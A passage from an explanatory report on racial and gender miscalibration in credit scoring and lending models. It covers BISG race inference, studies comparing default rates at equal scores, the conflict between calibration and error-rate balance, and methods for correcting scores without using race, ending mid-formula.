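Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are White, and a borrower with that surname lives in an area that is home to 3 in every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 in every 100,000 White Americans. Multiplying the surname share by the area rate gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White. That ratio is two to one, so the borrower has a 67% probability of being Black. Coots and colleagues used these probabilities as weights, so this borrower's repayments would count two-thirds towards the Black average and one-third towards the White average.

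Mixing people in this way usually shrinks the measured gap between groups. Suppose Black borrowers default at 15% and White borrowers at 10%. If 30% of the weight in the Black average comes from White borrowers, and 5% in the White average comes from Black borrowers, the measured rates are 13.5% and 10.25%. The gap falls from 5 points to 3.25.

BISG can also exaggerate a gap. Consider two neighbourhoods of equal size, one 80% Black with a default rate of 20%, and the other 20% Black with a default rate of 5%. An auditor who knows only where people live would estimate default rates of 17% for Black borrowers and 8% for White borrowers, a gap of 9 points. This estimate is correct if Black and White neighbours default at the same rate. If Black borrowers default one point less often than their White neighbours, the true gap is 8.4 points and the auditor has overstated it. If they default one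 point more often, the true gap is 9.6 points and the auditor has understated it.

Coots and colleagues cite evidence that inferring race from names and addresses may significantly understate racial disparities, in which case the platform's errors were larger than the audit suggests. They found similar results when they repeated their main analyses with each person assigned to their single most likely race and gender, instead of weighted by the probability of each. The choice between weights and labels therefore seems to matter little, but both versions rely on the same names and addresses, so both could understate the disparities.

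BISG estimates race partly from where someone lives, and neighbourhood may help to predict default for people of every race. Some of the error that the audit found for Black borrowers might therefore apply to everyone in certain neighbourhoods. The researchers would need borrowers' self-reported race to separate the two effects.

*Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, describes a debate between those who want companies to estimate race to detect discrimination and sceptics who emphasise how inaccurate the estimates are. Some analysts use even less information. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, by Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025), for example, relies on the racial make-up of zip codes.

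### Refused applicants

The profit and calibration results cover only people who received loans. If the platform overestimated some women's risk so badly that it refused them, those women don't appear in the 2019 data. The later applications include refusals, but nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

Coots and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to pricing. They point out that a lender could turn away minority applicants at random and then offer fair terms to the rest. Its profits would be the same for every group, so the test would not detect the discrimination.

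## How common are such errors in other credit scores, and which groups do they favour?

The fintech audit covered one lender and one kind of loan. Credit-bureau scores affect far more people, and several US studies have found that Black borrowers fall behind on payments more often than White borrowers with the same score. As in the audit, the scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk relative to that of White borrowers. VantageScore, the company behind one widely used score, has reported no such gap, largely because it measured race differently.

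### The same score, different risks

Bakker and colleagues ran the largest test so far, using their linked credit, census and tax records for more than 25 million people. The records include self-reported race. For people born between 1978 and 1985, they took each person's VantageScore 4.0 in 2016 and checked for any payment at least 90 days late over the next four years. The table gives the results at a score of 650, which lay between the Black and White median scores.

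| People with a score of 650 | Share 90 or more days late within four years |
|---|---|
| Black | 61% |
| Hispanic | 52% |
| American Indian and Alaska Native | 51% |
| White | 47% |
| Asian | 39% |
| Parents in the bottom fifth by income | 54% |
| Parents in the top fifth by income | 43% |
| Grew up in a county in the bottom fifth for repayment | 55% |
| Grew up in a county in the top fifth for repayment | 43% |

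Black borrowers were about 30% more likely to fall behind than White borrowers with the same score, and about 55% more likely than Asian borrowers with the same score. The gaps by family background are nearly as large as the gap between Black and White borrowers, but their exact size is less certain than their direction. *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026) summarises a July 2025 version of the study in which the gap by parental income was 13 points, not 11. The gap between Black and White borrowers was 14 points in both versions.

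These figures show that a score of 650 means different risks in different groups, so a lender that converts it into one estimate for everyone will be wrong about most groups. They can't show whether 61% is more than the score predicted, because VantageScore runs from 300 to 850 and isn't itself a probability. Bakker and colleagues calculate that taking account of race in the score would widen the average gap between Black and White people from 100 points to about 130.

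VantageScore's formula doesn't seem to be the cause, because the researchers found broadly similar patterns when they fitted their own model to the credit files. The racial gaps were even larger in percentage terms among people with no late payments on their reports. The error was largest for people in their early to mid-twenties.

The outcome in this test includes unpaid phone and utility bills that have gone to collection, so a lender can't assume that the 14-point gap applies to loans. Other evidence suggests that some of it does. Bakker and colleagues cite two mortgage studies, Bhutta and Canner (2013) and Bayer, Ferreira and Ross (2016), in which Black borrowers fell behind more often than White borrowers with similar scores. The fintech audit found the same for personal loans.

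### What income and wealth explain

An obvious explanation is that people with the same score have different amounts of money. To test how much income matters, Bakker and colleagues first looked at the whole repayment gap between Black and White people in their twenties, without holding scores equal. A person one percentile higher in the income distribution was 0.35 percentage points less likely to have a serious delinquency. Black people were about 16 percentiles lower than White people on average, so income accounts for

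0.35 × 16 = 5.6 points

of a 37-point gap, or about 15%. The true share is probably lower, because people with higher incomes tend to have other advantages that help them repay, and the 0.35 includes the effect of those advantages.

More detailed data on income didn't change the result much. The researchers allowed for 100,000 possible paths for a person's income over five years, and income still explained only 19% of the gap. Adding savings and net wealth, available for about 7,200 people, raised the share to 33%. The same data explained 45% of the gap by parental income, but some of those people lived with their parents, and the survey counted the parents' wealth as theirs. Among people who lived alone or with a spouse, the share was 33%.

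Large gaps remained among people with high incomes. Among those who earned more than $100,000 in each of the five years, Black people were still 22 points more likely than White people to have a serious delinquency. The gap was 37 points among those who earned more than $300,000 every year, though that group included only 4,100 people.

Algorithmic redlining concerns the gap that remains between people with the same score. The *Online Appendix* to the study reports a gap of 21 points between Black and White people in their twenties, of which income explains at most 12%. Income and wealth together explain 42% of the gap in the sample of 7,200 people but only 22% among the 1,900 who lived alone or with a spouse. Wealth may therefore account for a good part of the miscalibration, but these samples are too small to show how much. A lender that added only income to its files would probably leave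 most of the error in place.

Coots and colleagues suggested that their results might reflect differences in the help people can get from friends and relatives. Bakker and colleagues surveyed 702 Americans aged 22 to 30 online and found some evidence on this. Black respondents were 11 percentage points more likely than White respondents with similar education and backgrounds to have missed a payment in the past year. The difference fell to 8 points once the researchers accounted for how much money people gave to others and how much they could borrow from them. It fell to 2 points once they also accounted for how often others had asked for help.

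Frequent requests for help may be a sign that a person's whole circle is short of money, so that may be weaker support than it appears. The researchers doubt that transfers between friends and relatives can fully explain the gap.

They have firmer evidence about the effect of where people grew up, from comparing children whose families moved between counties at different ages, including siblings who made the same move. For each extra year of childhood in a county where repayment was one percentage point higher, a child's chance of repaying as an adult rose by about 0.02 percentage points. Over 25 years that adds up to half a point, so childhood surroundings account for roughly half the difference between hometowns. Adult income explained little of this effect. Credit files contain nothing about a borrower's childhood, and a lender could hardly ask about it without raising new questions of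 fairness.

### The ZIP-code dispute

The US Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) had found a similar racial pattern nearly two decades earlier. Federal Reserve staff followed 301,536 credit records for 18 months from June 2003. They took race mainly from Social Security records and filled gaps with statistical estimates. Black borrowers fell seriously behind on payments more often than other borrowers with similar scores, as did single people and residents of low-income or mostly Black neighbourhoods. Asian, married and foreign-born borrowers did better than their scores implied. These results held after the staff allowed for estimated income and location.

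The staff also built their own scoring model and refitted it using data on people of a single race, so that no input could gain weight by standing in for race. Scores barely changed, which suggests that the racial gap came from relevant facts missing from the files rather than from proxies for race.

VantageScore, by contrast, concluded that its own scores were not statistically biased. Its *Testing Credit Scoring Models for Statistical Bias* (2018) sorted borrowers into 17 score bands and compared groups' default rates on credit cards and first mortgages within each band. The company didn't know borrowers' race, so it used census data on their ZIP codes. No difference in any band reached its threshold for statistical significance. According to Bakker and colleagues, a 2022 VantageScore user guide reported the same result with data from 2014 to 2016. The company's *Lender FAQs* repeat the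 claim that its scores show no statistical bias towards any protected group.

Bakker and colleagues repeated the 2022 analysis on their own data. They got VantageScore's result when they estimated race from ZIP codes, but the gap appeared when they used self-reported race. They conclude that the ZIP-code method is the main reason for the disagreement.

ZIP codes, like BISG, can hide a gap between groups by mixing them. Suppose two ZIP codes each have 1,000 residents with a score of 650, and in both, 61% of the Black residents and 47% of the White residents will fall behind on payments.

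| | Black residents | White residents | Share who fall behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ZIP code | 400 | 600 | 52.6% |
| Second ZIP code | 100 | 900 | 48.4% |

An analyst who knows only the ZIP codes, and weights residents by their ZIP code's racial shares, estimates that 51.8% of Black residents and 50.1% of White residents fall behind. The 14-point gap has shrunk to 1.7 points. In general, if each group's rate is the same everywhere,

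measured gap = true gap × Var(s) / (q(1 − q)),

where s is the Black share of a ZIP code's residents with that score, Var(s) is the variance of that share across ZIP codes, and q is the overall Black share. Here the multiplier is 0.0225/0.1875, or 0.12. It would equal 1 only if every ZIP code were entirely Black or entirely White.

The analyst could recover the true gap by dividing the difference between the two ZIP codes' rates (4.2 points) by the difference in their Black shares (0.3), which gives 14 points. But this works only if each racial group falls behind at the same rate in both ZIP codes. ZIP codes can also give good estimates if they are segregated enough. Bakker and colleagues estimated median credit scores from ZIP codes where more than 60% of residents belonged to one group, and got 602 for Black people and 737 for White people. The true medians were 604 and 743.

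Federal Reserve staff ranked people by credit score on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that White people averaged 28.4 points more than Black people. When they estimated race from the racial make-up of people's census blocks, which are much smaller than ZIP codes, the difference fell to 15.1 points. This gap was in scores, not repayment, but grouping people of different races by area would affect estimates of both.

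Even VantageScore's own figures from 2018 give some reason to doubt the company's description of its results as "no measurable differences". The company set its threshold at 8.84 on the chi-square statistic, a standard measure of how far two rates differ relative to chance. The usual threshold for a single comparison is 3.84. The higher threshold makes sense for keeping the risk of any false alarm across 17 comparisons to 5%, but it can miss a small difference that recurs in many bands. Of the 34 comparisons for Black borrowers, eight exceeded 3.84, whereas chance alone would produce about two. For Hispanic borrowers, only one of the 34 did. These statistics don't show which way the differences ran, and the differences could be small.

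### Why mortgage applicants might look different

Bakker and colleagues mention one other study that conflicts with theirs, the 2024 version of *How Costly is Noise?*, which they say found no calibration bias among mortgage applicants. In the 2021 version, however, Blattner and Nelson report that default rates at a given score do differ between groups, and argue that noise alone could produce this pattern. The two teams therefore disagree about the cause of the gaps as well as whether they exist.

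The choice of sample may also matter. People who apply for a mortgage usually have a steady income and some savings, so Black and White applicants with the same score may be more alike in ways that the score misses. In the *Online Appendix*, the median score among recent mortgage borrowers is 670 for Black people and 749 for White people, a gap of 79 points, compared with 139 points among all adults. But similar scores don't guarantee similar risk at each score. The two mortgage studies from 2013 and 2016 found that Black borrowers still fell behind more often, so selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

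Another likely reason is that Blattner and Nelson combined all minorities into one group. Suppose that group was 30% Black, 45% Hispanic and 25% Asian. At the rates Bakker and colleagues found for a score of 650, about 51% of its members would fall behind, compared with 47% of White people. Combining the groups would cut a 14-point gap to about four points, because Asian borrowers' low delinquency rate offsets Black borrowers' high one. Blattner and Nelson also inferred race from names and addresses, which would usually shrink the gap further, and their measure of default left out unpaid utility bills. Rerunning the test on mortgage applicants in the linked census data could separate these explanations.

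### Women, immigrants and older borrowers

Men and women have almost identical average credit scores. In 2020, White men and White women both averaged 719, while Black men averaged 620 and Black women 622. Bakker and colleagues therefore didn't report whether men and women with the same score repay equally often. Equal scores could still overestimate women's risk if women are more likely to repay. The fintech audit and IPA's results from the Dominican Republic both suggest that models that exclude gender do overestimate it, but neither covers a major credit-bureau score.

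The main US evidence on immigrants is the Federal Reserve's finding that foreign-born borrowers, particularly recent arrivals, repaid better than their credit scores implied. Fed staff attributed this to short credit histories, which make new immigrants' files resemble those of young adults, who tend to repay less reliably.

Later research is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it. *Immigration and Credit in America* (Cookson, Guttman-Kenney and Mullins, 2025) identified about two million immigrants in US credit records as people who received a Social Security number at age 21 or later. When these immigrants first entered the credit market, their scores were on average 20 to 35 points higher than other people's, and they went on to have fewer delinquencies. But they had lower credit-card limits for up to a decade and were less likely to get car loans and mortgages. We would expect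 people with higher scores to have fewer delinquencies, so these averages can't show whether the immigrants' scores were high enough. Their slow access to credit suggests that lenders also penalise short credit histories in ways the score doesn't capture.

Federal Reserve staff found a smaller error in older people's scores, which were slightly too low, while younger people's were somewhat too high. This happened because the length of a person's credit history partly stood in for age. When the staff refitted their model to prevent this, older people's scores rose, but recent immigrants' scores, which were already too low, fell further. Dropping the length of credit history altogether would have made the model less accurate, because a long history also predicts repayment among people of the same age.

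There is much less evidence from outside the United States. Bakker and colleagues cite a British study by Dobbie and colleagues (2021) that found bias against immigrants and older people in consumer lending. These groups match those in the Federal Reserve's results, but bias in lending can come from the people making decisions as well as from a score.

### Which way the errors run

The table compares the main tests. "Underestimated" means that members of the group fell behind more often than others with the same score or estimate.

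| Study | Population | Score | Outcome | Direction and size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakker and colleagues | US adults born 1978–1985 | VantageScore 4.0 | Any account 90 or more days late within four years | Black risk underestimated and Asian risk overestimated: 61% and 39% at a score of 650, against 47% for White people |
| Federal Reserve | National US sample, 2003–2004 | Three general credit scores | Serious delinquency within 18 months | Black risk underestimated; Asian and immigrant risk overestimated |
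| VantageScore | US credit-card and mortgage borrowers, with race estimated from ZIP codes | VantageScore 4.0 | 90 or more days late | No significant difference |
| Blattner and Nelson | US mortgage applicants, 2009–2017 | VantageScore 3.0 | Another loan 90 or more days late within two years | Default rates change less with the score for minority and low-income applicants |
| Coots and colleagues | US fintech borrowers, 2019 | Rebuilt model of one lender | Default on a three-year loan | Black risk clearly underestimated; women's risk slightly overestimated |

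Evidence of such errors is strongest for Black borrowers in the United States. Studies of general credit scores, mortgages and personal loans have all found that models underestimate their risk relative to that of White borrowers. There is less evidence that models overestimate women's risk, and it comes mainly from individual lenders.

A group can still get poor terms overall when an error is in its favour. Black Americans had an average score of 621 in 2020, compared with 719 for White Americans, so they still had much less access to credit. Lenders may also offset the error. The Federal Reserve's staff found that Black borrowers appeared to pay somewhat higher interest on car and instalment loans than White borrowers with similar scores.

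These errors could favour a different group in other countries or for other kinds of loan. They favour whichever group repays less often than its credit files suggest, and that depends on what local credit bureaus record, who applies and which debts count as defaults.

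## Is matching predicted to actual default the right test of fairness?

Bakker and colleagues found two patterns in the same US credit records. Black borrowers fell behind on payments more often than White borrowers with the same score, so the scores favour Black borrowers by that measure. But among people who kept up with their payments, Black borrowers had lower scores, so the scores are too harsh on them by this one. Which pattern is unfair depends on what obligations a lender has to the people it scores.

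### The case for accuracy

Part of every interest rate pays for defaulted loans. Two borrowers who are equally likely to default cost the lender the same, so if one pays more, that borrower is covering someone else's risk. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical files, group A defaulted at 14%, group B defaulted at 9%, and everyone paid 20%. If each person borrows $1,000, the lender earns $9,600 less from A than its 8% target requires and $9,600 more from B. On average, the error costs each member of B $12 and saves each member of A $48. Nobody decided that B should subsidize A, and B may well be the poorer group.

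Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should usually estimate risk as accurately as they can and then treat people of similar risk alike. With a well-chosen cutoff, they say, this rule maximises a natural measure of welfare for every group. A lender that sets its cutoff at the break-even point approves every loan it expects to pay for itself. If it set a stricter cutoff for one group, it would refuse some of those loans, and if it set a looser one, it would add loans that lose money on average. They regard calibration as largely a by-product of accuracy. A bank that scores everyone by zip code fails their standard even if it passes a calibration check.

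The Cato Institute (2022), a libertarian think tank, also defends basing loans on financial variables that accurately predict repayment. Greater accuracy can widen access to credit. Albanesi and Vamossy found that their more accurate model improved the standing of young and low-income consumers and, in their main sample, of minority consumers.

### Why people default

A lender can predict default accurately and still charge people for circumstances they did not choose. Bakker and colleagues found that parents' credit scores account for roughly a third of the repayment gaps by race and by parental income. The scores still helped explain the gaps after the researchers controlled for the income and wealth of both parent and child.

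The racial gap also varies widely by place. White people who grew up in Norfolk County, Massachusetts, and DuPage County, Illinois, repay at about the same rate, but the repayment rate for Black people from Norfolk is 32 percentage points higher than for Black people from DuPage. Differences between the families in the two counties probably don't fully explain this, because Bakker and colleagues found that the longer children lived in a county, the closer their later repayment came to the local rate for their own racial group. They suggest, more tentatively, that events such as the collapse of the Freedman's Savings Bank, which served formerly enslaved people, can shape financial behaviour for generations.

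Differences in income and wealth explain less than half of the repayment gaps in the credit-bureau data. Bakker and colleagues also cite an experiment in which giving people $1,000 a month for three years had no significant effect on delinquencies. There is therefore stronger evidence that default reflects inherited disadvantage than that it reflects low income or wealth in adulthood.

People can also disagree about which unpaid bills should count. Medical bills were the second most common source of serious delinquency among the young adults in the study, after phone, utility and similar bills. VantageScore 4.0 no longer uses medical bills. A calibration check only tests whether a score predicts a chosen outcome, so people have to decide separately whether that outcome should include medical bills.

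Another objection is that expensive credit causes some of the defaults that seem to justify its price. An article in The Emancipator asserts that high rates and fees make borrowers more likely to default, which damages their credit further. If the effect is large enough, overestimating a group's risk can raise its default rate to match the estimate. Suppose the members of a group default 5% of the time when they pay 13.7% interest and 20% of the time when they pay 35%. Under the one-year pricing rule, the lender earns 8% at either rate. A lender that assumes a 20% risk will charge 35%, observe a 20% default rate and conclude it was right. A calibration check would show no error, even though the same people could have borrowed at 13.7%.

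That example assumes a very strong effect, and the evidence that the effect exists is mixed. In survey data that Bakker and colleagues analysed, 6.9% of Black adults and 2.3% of White adults reported a payday loan in the past year. In their own survey of young adults, accounting for the use of payday loans, pawnshops, "buy now, pay later" plans and similar products reduced the 11-point gap in missed payments between Black and White respondents to about 5 points. But people often turn to such lenders because they are already short of money, so using these products may be a symptom of financial trouble rather than a cause. Phone and utility contracts also have standard terms, which leaves less room for unequal prices to affect repayment. Bakker and colleagues leave the effect of credit scores on repayment to future research.

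Even if disadvantage explains most of the difference in default rates, lenders that ignore the difference pass the cost of failed loans on to their other borrowers, whether or not those borrowers are better off. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might sometimes be justified, for example to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. Setting such standards deliberately would be better than relying on a modelling error, because people could debate the policy and aim it at those who need it. Bakker and colleagues prefer to act earlier, through programmes such as financial coaching for children and young adults.

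Calibration is therefore a good test of whether a lender has added its own error to existing differences between groups, but it doesn't test whether those differences are just.

### People who repay

Error-rate balance is a different standard, which compares people by whether they eventually repaid. It requires that people who repay receive similar scores whatever their group, and that the same hold for people who default. This has an appeal for borrowers, since someone who pays every bill on time can reasonably ask why she had a worse score than others who did the same.

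Bakker and colleagues applied this standard to people born between 1978 and 1985, using their scores in 2016 and their payments over the next four years.

| Average credit score in 2016 | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 681 | 578 | 635 | 721 |
| No payment 90 or more days late by 2020 | 735 | 660 | 699 | 752 |
| At least one payment that late by 2020 | 591 | 552 | 582 | 617 |

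Among people who avoided serious delinquency, Black people's credit scores averaged 75 points lower than White people's. The difference matters because lenders usually classify scores above 660 as "prime". The average White person in this group was well above that cutoff, and the average Black person was just below it.

Some of the people in the middle row had missed payments before 2016, which would lower their scores. A stricter comparison includes only people with spotless records before and after the score. Horwich reports that among 25-year-olds in this group, Black people scored over 30 points lower than White people, Hispanic people scored 13 points lower, and Asian people scored 10 points higher. The gap between Black and White people shrank by more than half by middle age.

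These people had no late payments, so something else in their files must have lowered their scores. Bakker and colleagues did not test what it was, but credit limits are one possibility. Scores depend partly on how much of their available credit people use, so a low limit can lower the score of someone who pays reliably. Black and White people in the study had roughly similar credit-card debts, but Black people used 46% of their available card credit on average, compared with 29% for White people.

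### Why one score can't meet both standards

Better modelling usually cannot satisfy both standards. Suppose a lender gives every applicant a score of either 5% or 25%, and the scores are perfectly calibrated in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of group A scores 25%, compared with a tenth of group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 5% | 500 people: 25 default, 475 repay | 900 people: 45 default, 855 repay |
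| Score of 25% | 500 people: 125 default, 375 repay | 100 people: 25 default, 75 repay |
| Default rate | 15% | 7% |
| Repayers with the high score | 375 of 850 (44%) | 75 of 930 (8%) |
| Defaulters with the high score | 125 of 150 (83%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |

The lender has made no error about either group, and everyone with the same score has the same risk. Yet members of A who repay are more than five times as likely to have had the high score as members of B who repay. Under the one-year pricing rule, the interest rate is 13.7% for the low score and 44% for the high score, so borrowers who repay are charged an average of 27% in A and 16% in B.

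The conflict does not depend on these particular numbers. Let d be a group's default rate, x the average score of its defaulters and y the average score of its repayers. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals its default rate:

d = d·x + (1 − d)·y,

which rearranges to

d / (1 − d) = y / (1 − x).

Error-rate balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. The right-hand side is then the same for both, so their default rates must be equal. The only exception is a perfect score, which gives every defaulter a predicted risk of 100% and every repayer 0%. Jon Kleinberg and co-authors, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, published versions of this result in 2017. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) summarises it by calling the standards incompatible except in trivial cases.

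*Beyond Aggregate Calibration*, a study of about 1.3 million LendingClub loans, found nearly identical calibration for low-, middle- and high-income borrowers, although the model identified a much larger share of low-income defaulters than of high-income ones. The study presents this gap as severe misclassification hidden by good calibration, but we would also expect a gap in that direction from an accurate model if low-income borrowers defaulted more often.

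The two standards call for opposite changes to Black borrowers' credit scores. Calibrating scores by race would widen the average gap between Black and White people, and would presumably lower the scores of all Black borrowers, including those who repay. Raising the scores of Black borrowers who repay to match those of White borrowers who repay would make the scores underestimate Black borrowers' risk even more than they already do.

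### What balanced error rates would require

Suppose the lender in the example charges everyone 20% interest and refuses high-risk applicants, because it breaks even at a default risk of 16.7%. It turns away 44% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, and 8% of those in group B. To lower A's figure to 8%, it would have to approve about 409 of A's 500 high-risk applicants. About 102 of them would default, and the lender would lose an average of 10 cents per dollar lent to them. It could instead raise B's figure to 44% by refusing about 353 people with a 5% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that balancing error rates often means misclassifying people in this way, which can harm members of every group.

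The error rates also depend on who applies. If another 1,000 people from group A applied, each with a 5% risk of default, the share of A's repayers with the high score would fall from 44% to 21%. The lender could bring this about by advertising to low-risk customers, without changing how it treats anyone who had already applied.

Still, unequal error rates can reveal that scores are too coarse to separate many good borrowers from risky ones, which a calibration check can miss. From new information, such as bank transactions, the lender might learn that two-thirds of the people with a score of 25% really have a 5% risk and the other third have a 65% risk. With the updated scores, the share of repayers with a high score would fall from 44% to 7% in A and from 8% to 1% in B. The old scores were calibrated, but they overstated the risk of many of A's good borrowers. A large gap in error rates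 is therefore a reason to look for better information, but a poor reason to change the scores of people whose risk the lender has already estimated well.

### Is it good to have your risk underestimated?

A lender that underestimates someone's risk may charge that person less or approve a loan it would otherwise refuse. Coots and colleagues estimated the size of each effect in the fintech audit by adding race and gender to their rebuilt model. Black borrowers' average interest rate rose by 0.8 percentage points, and their approval rate fell by 3 points. Men's average interest rate rose by 0.3 points, and their approval rate fell by half a point.

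For people who would have received the loan anyway, a lower price is plainly a benefit. They owe less each month, which may also make them a little less likely to default. The extra approvals are more of a gamble. Suppose a borrower gains b from a loan that she repays and loses h if she defaults. The loan is worth taking, on average, if

(1 − p)·b > p·h.

If an applicant has a 22% risk of default, a loan benefits her on average as long as the harm from defaulting is less than about 3.5 times the gain from repaying. That could be true of a loan for a car that gets her to a job, and false of a loan that only delays a crisis. The lender's cutoff doesn't determine whether the loan would benefit her, because it reflects the lender's gains and losses.

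Some evidence suggests that borrowing helps. Kumar and colleagues describe unequal access to credit as a large factor in economic disparities between groups. Bakker and colleagues cite research that found benefits from higher student-loan limits, and other work linking access to credit with children's later incomes. But these studies concern wider access in general, and someone who gets a loan only because the lender underestimated her risk is more likely than most borrowers to default.

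The evidence of harm is also indirect. Late payments and similar marks account for most of the difference in young adults' credit scores, including about 65% of the gap between Black and White people. A missed payment stays on a US credit report for seven years, and low scores tend to last. Bakker and colleagues ranked people in their twenties by credit score and found that the second-lowest fifth trailed the second-highest by 134 points in 2008 and still by 122 points in 2020. A failed loan could therefore make borrowing harder for years, although these figures don't separate the effect of the loan from whatever caused the missed payments. Comparing applicants just above and just below a lender's cutoff would better isolate the loan's effect.

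The benefits and harms also fall on different people. Underestimating Black borrowers' average risk may have helped some of them borrow cheaply and drawn others into debts they could not repay. It did not help lenders tell these borrowers apart.

### Is "redlining" the right word?

In the audit, Black borrowers received favourable prices, and nobody appears to have intended to harm them. Calling the result "redlining" can therefore mislead readers about who lost out, because most will assume that the algorithm harmed Black borrowers, and perhaps that somebody intended it to. The word also has other uses in lending, such as in a report for credit unions by the anthropologist Wrapp, which connects "technological redlining" with the risks of alternative credit scoring.

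A defender of the term "algorithmic redlining" could reply that it refers to a mechanism, pricing or refusing people based on something other than their own risk, which can hurt different groups in different places. This description fits coarse scores well. A bank that refuses everyone in a risky zip code, including those with good incomes and clean records, is doing much the same as the FHA did when it gave the neighbourhood more weight than the applicant.

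The reply is less convincing for the errors in the audit. The FHA gave race far too much weight, whereas the fintech platform gave it none, and Black borrowers would have paid more if the model had included race. Someone who took the word "redlining" literally might also choose the wrong remedy and remove neighbourhood and other proxies for race from the model. In the example of the divided city, deleting neighbourhood more than doubled the average error for each group.

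A writer who uses "miscalibration" has to say which group's risk the lender got wrong and in which direction, because the word doesn't imply a victim or a motive. "Algorithmic redlining" is clearer if people use it only for errors that disadvantage a group. By that definition, the audit found mild redlining against women in the platform's prices and none against Black borrowers.

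## Can the errors be corrected without using race or gender?

The most direct correction is to give the model the race and gender information it lacks. When Coots and colleagues did this with their rebuilt version of the fintech platform's risk model, its estimates matched actual default rates in every group. They then used this model to simulate the lender's decisions.

| Group | Change in approval rate | Change in average interest rate |
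|---|---|---|
| Black | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| White, Hispanic and Asian | about +1 point | little change |
| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Women | +1.5 points | little change |

More women were approved, but their average price barely changed. One possible reason is that the newly approved women were riskier than those already approved, so their higher prices would have offset the reductions from lower risk estimates.

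The aware model used probabilities of race and gender inferred from names and addresses, so a White borrower whose surname and address are more typical of Black borrowers would also have paid more. US law bars lenders from using a model like this, and Coots and colleagues offer the simulation only as an illustration.

### Why the ranking barely changes

Adding race and gender raised the model's AUC only from 66.5% to 66.7%, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The AUC compares pairs of one defaulter and one repayer, so it depends only on the order of the estimates. A model can therefore fix its calibration and hardly get better at ranking borrowers.

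If a lender raises every Black borrower's estimated risk by two percentage points, the order among Black borrowers and the order among everyone else stay the same. A Black borrower and a borrower who isn't Black can change places, but only if their estimates were less than two points apart. In the audit's data, about a fifth of the pairs of one defaulter and one repayer include exactly one Black borrower.

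Reordering those pairs doesn't gain much either. If two borrowers have risks of 14% and 12% and only one defaults, it is the riskier one just 54% of the time, so putting them in the right order raises the chance of ranking the defaulter as riskier from 46% to 54%. At risks like these, even reordering a quarter of the mixed pairs would raise the AUC by less than half a point.

Prices are much more sensitive. Under the one-year pricing rule with an 8% target, raising an estimate from 10% to 12% raises the interest rate from 20% to 22.7%.

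### One file, one estimate

A lender that can't use race or gender has to give the same estimate to everyone with the same file. In the earlier example of 1,000 identical files, the 200 members of group A defaulted at 14% and the 800 members of group B at 9%. Whatever estimate e the lender chooses, the two errors differ by the same amount:

(e − 9%) − (e − 14%) = 5 points.

The lender can decide which group bears the error, but can't remove it without more information about the applicants. The table shows the main corrections applied to these 1,000 people.

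| Method | Estimate for A (defaults at 14%) | Estimate for B (defaults at 9%) | Group data in development? | Group data in the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind model | 10% | 10% | No | No |
| Aware model | 14% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Recalibration by group | 14% | 9% | Yes | Yes |
| Training on equal numbers from each group | 11.5% | 11.5% | Yes | No |
| Averaging out the attribute | 10% | 10% | Yes | No |
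| Most favourable estimate | 9% | 9% | Yes | No |
| Recording the missing predictor | 14% on average | 9% on average | No | No |

Only the method in the last row corrects the errors for both groups without using group membership, and it works only if the lender knows what the missing predictor is and can measure it.

### Recalibration

To recalibrate by group, a lender keeps its model and adds a conversion table for each group. In the example, a score of 10% becomes 14% for members of A and 9% for members of B. This works even if the lender buys the score from another company that keeps its formula secret. The lender needs enough past loans to members of each group at each score, and must know or estimate each new applicant's group.

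Recalibration corrects the estimate of a group's average risk at each score. It can't separate good borrowers from bad ones who have the same score, so it wouldn't help the creditworthy applicants whom a bank refuses because of their zip code.

Lenders can also recalibrate scores by comparing them with recent defaults across the whole portfolio. This corrects errors that all groups share, such as those that follow a recession. It would change nothing in the example, because the overall default rate is already 10%.

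Coots and colleagues cite work by Zilong Liu and Hongyan Liang, who found that consumer credit scores overestimated the risk of female subprime borrowers. Liang has urged lenders to recalibrate their models and keep auditing their scorecards, according to Gies College of Business (2025). If a lender can't use gender in the decision, the audit is still straightforward, but recalibrating the model is harder.

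Correcting risk estimates for groups defined by one trait can also make them less accurate for people in groups defined by another. Suppose equal numbers of Black men and Black women have an estimated default risk of 10%, but 15% of the men and 9% of the women default. Recalibrating by race raises all their estimates to 12%. The model had overestimated the women's risk by one percentage point, and it now overestimates it by three.

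Multicalibration, which Ursula Hébert-Johnson and co-authors introduced in 2018, deals with this problem. The modeller lists all the groups that matter, including overlapping ones such as women, Black borrowers and Black women. An algorithm then looks for any group and range of scores where the average estimate is off by more than a set tolerance, shifts those estimates to the right level, and searches again. Shifting the estimates of a share w of the population by their average error d lowers the mean squared error by

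w × d².

In the example, raising A's estimates by four percentage points lowers the mean squared error by 0.2 × 0.04², or 0.00032, and lowering B's by one point lowers it by another 0.00008. Together these explain the small improvement from 0.0900 to 0.0896 that came from using the correct default rates. Each shift reduces the error by at least a minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the search must end.

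If the list includes race or gender, the finished model must use them to make its estimates, so it is an aware model. A lender could instead limit the list to groups that can be identified from the file, such as people with thin files or residents of a neighbourhood. That would correct a model that fits those people badly, but members of A and B with identical files would still get the same estimate.

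### Averaging out the attribute

Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, propose a method that uses group membership to fit the model but not to score anyone. They illustrated it with data from a US programme that profiles unemployed workers. For lending, it would work as follows:

1. Fit an aware model, which gives a default rate for each file in each group, a(x) and b(x).
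2. Calculate both rates for every applicant, regardless of the applicant's own group.
3. Average them using the groups' shares of the whole population, Q and 1 − Q:

m(x) = Q·a(x) + (1 − Q)·b(x).

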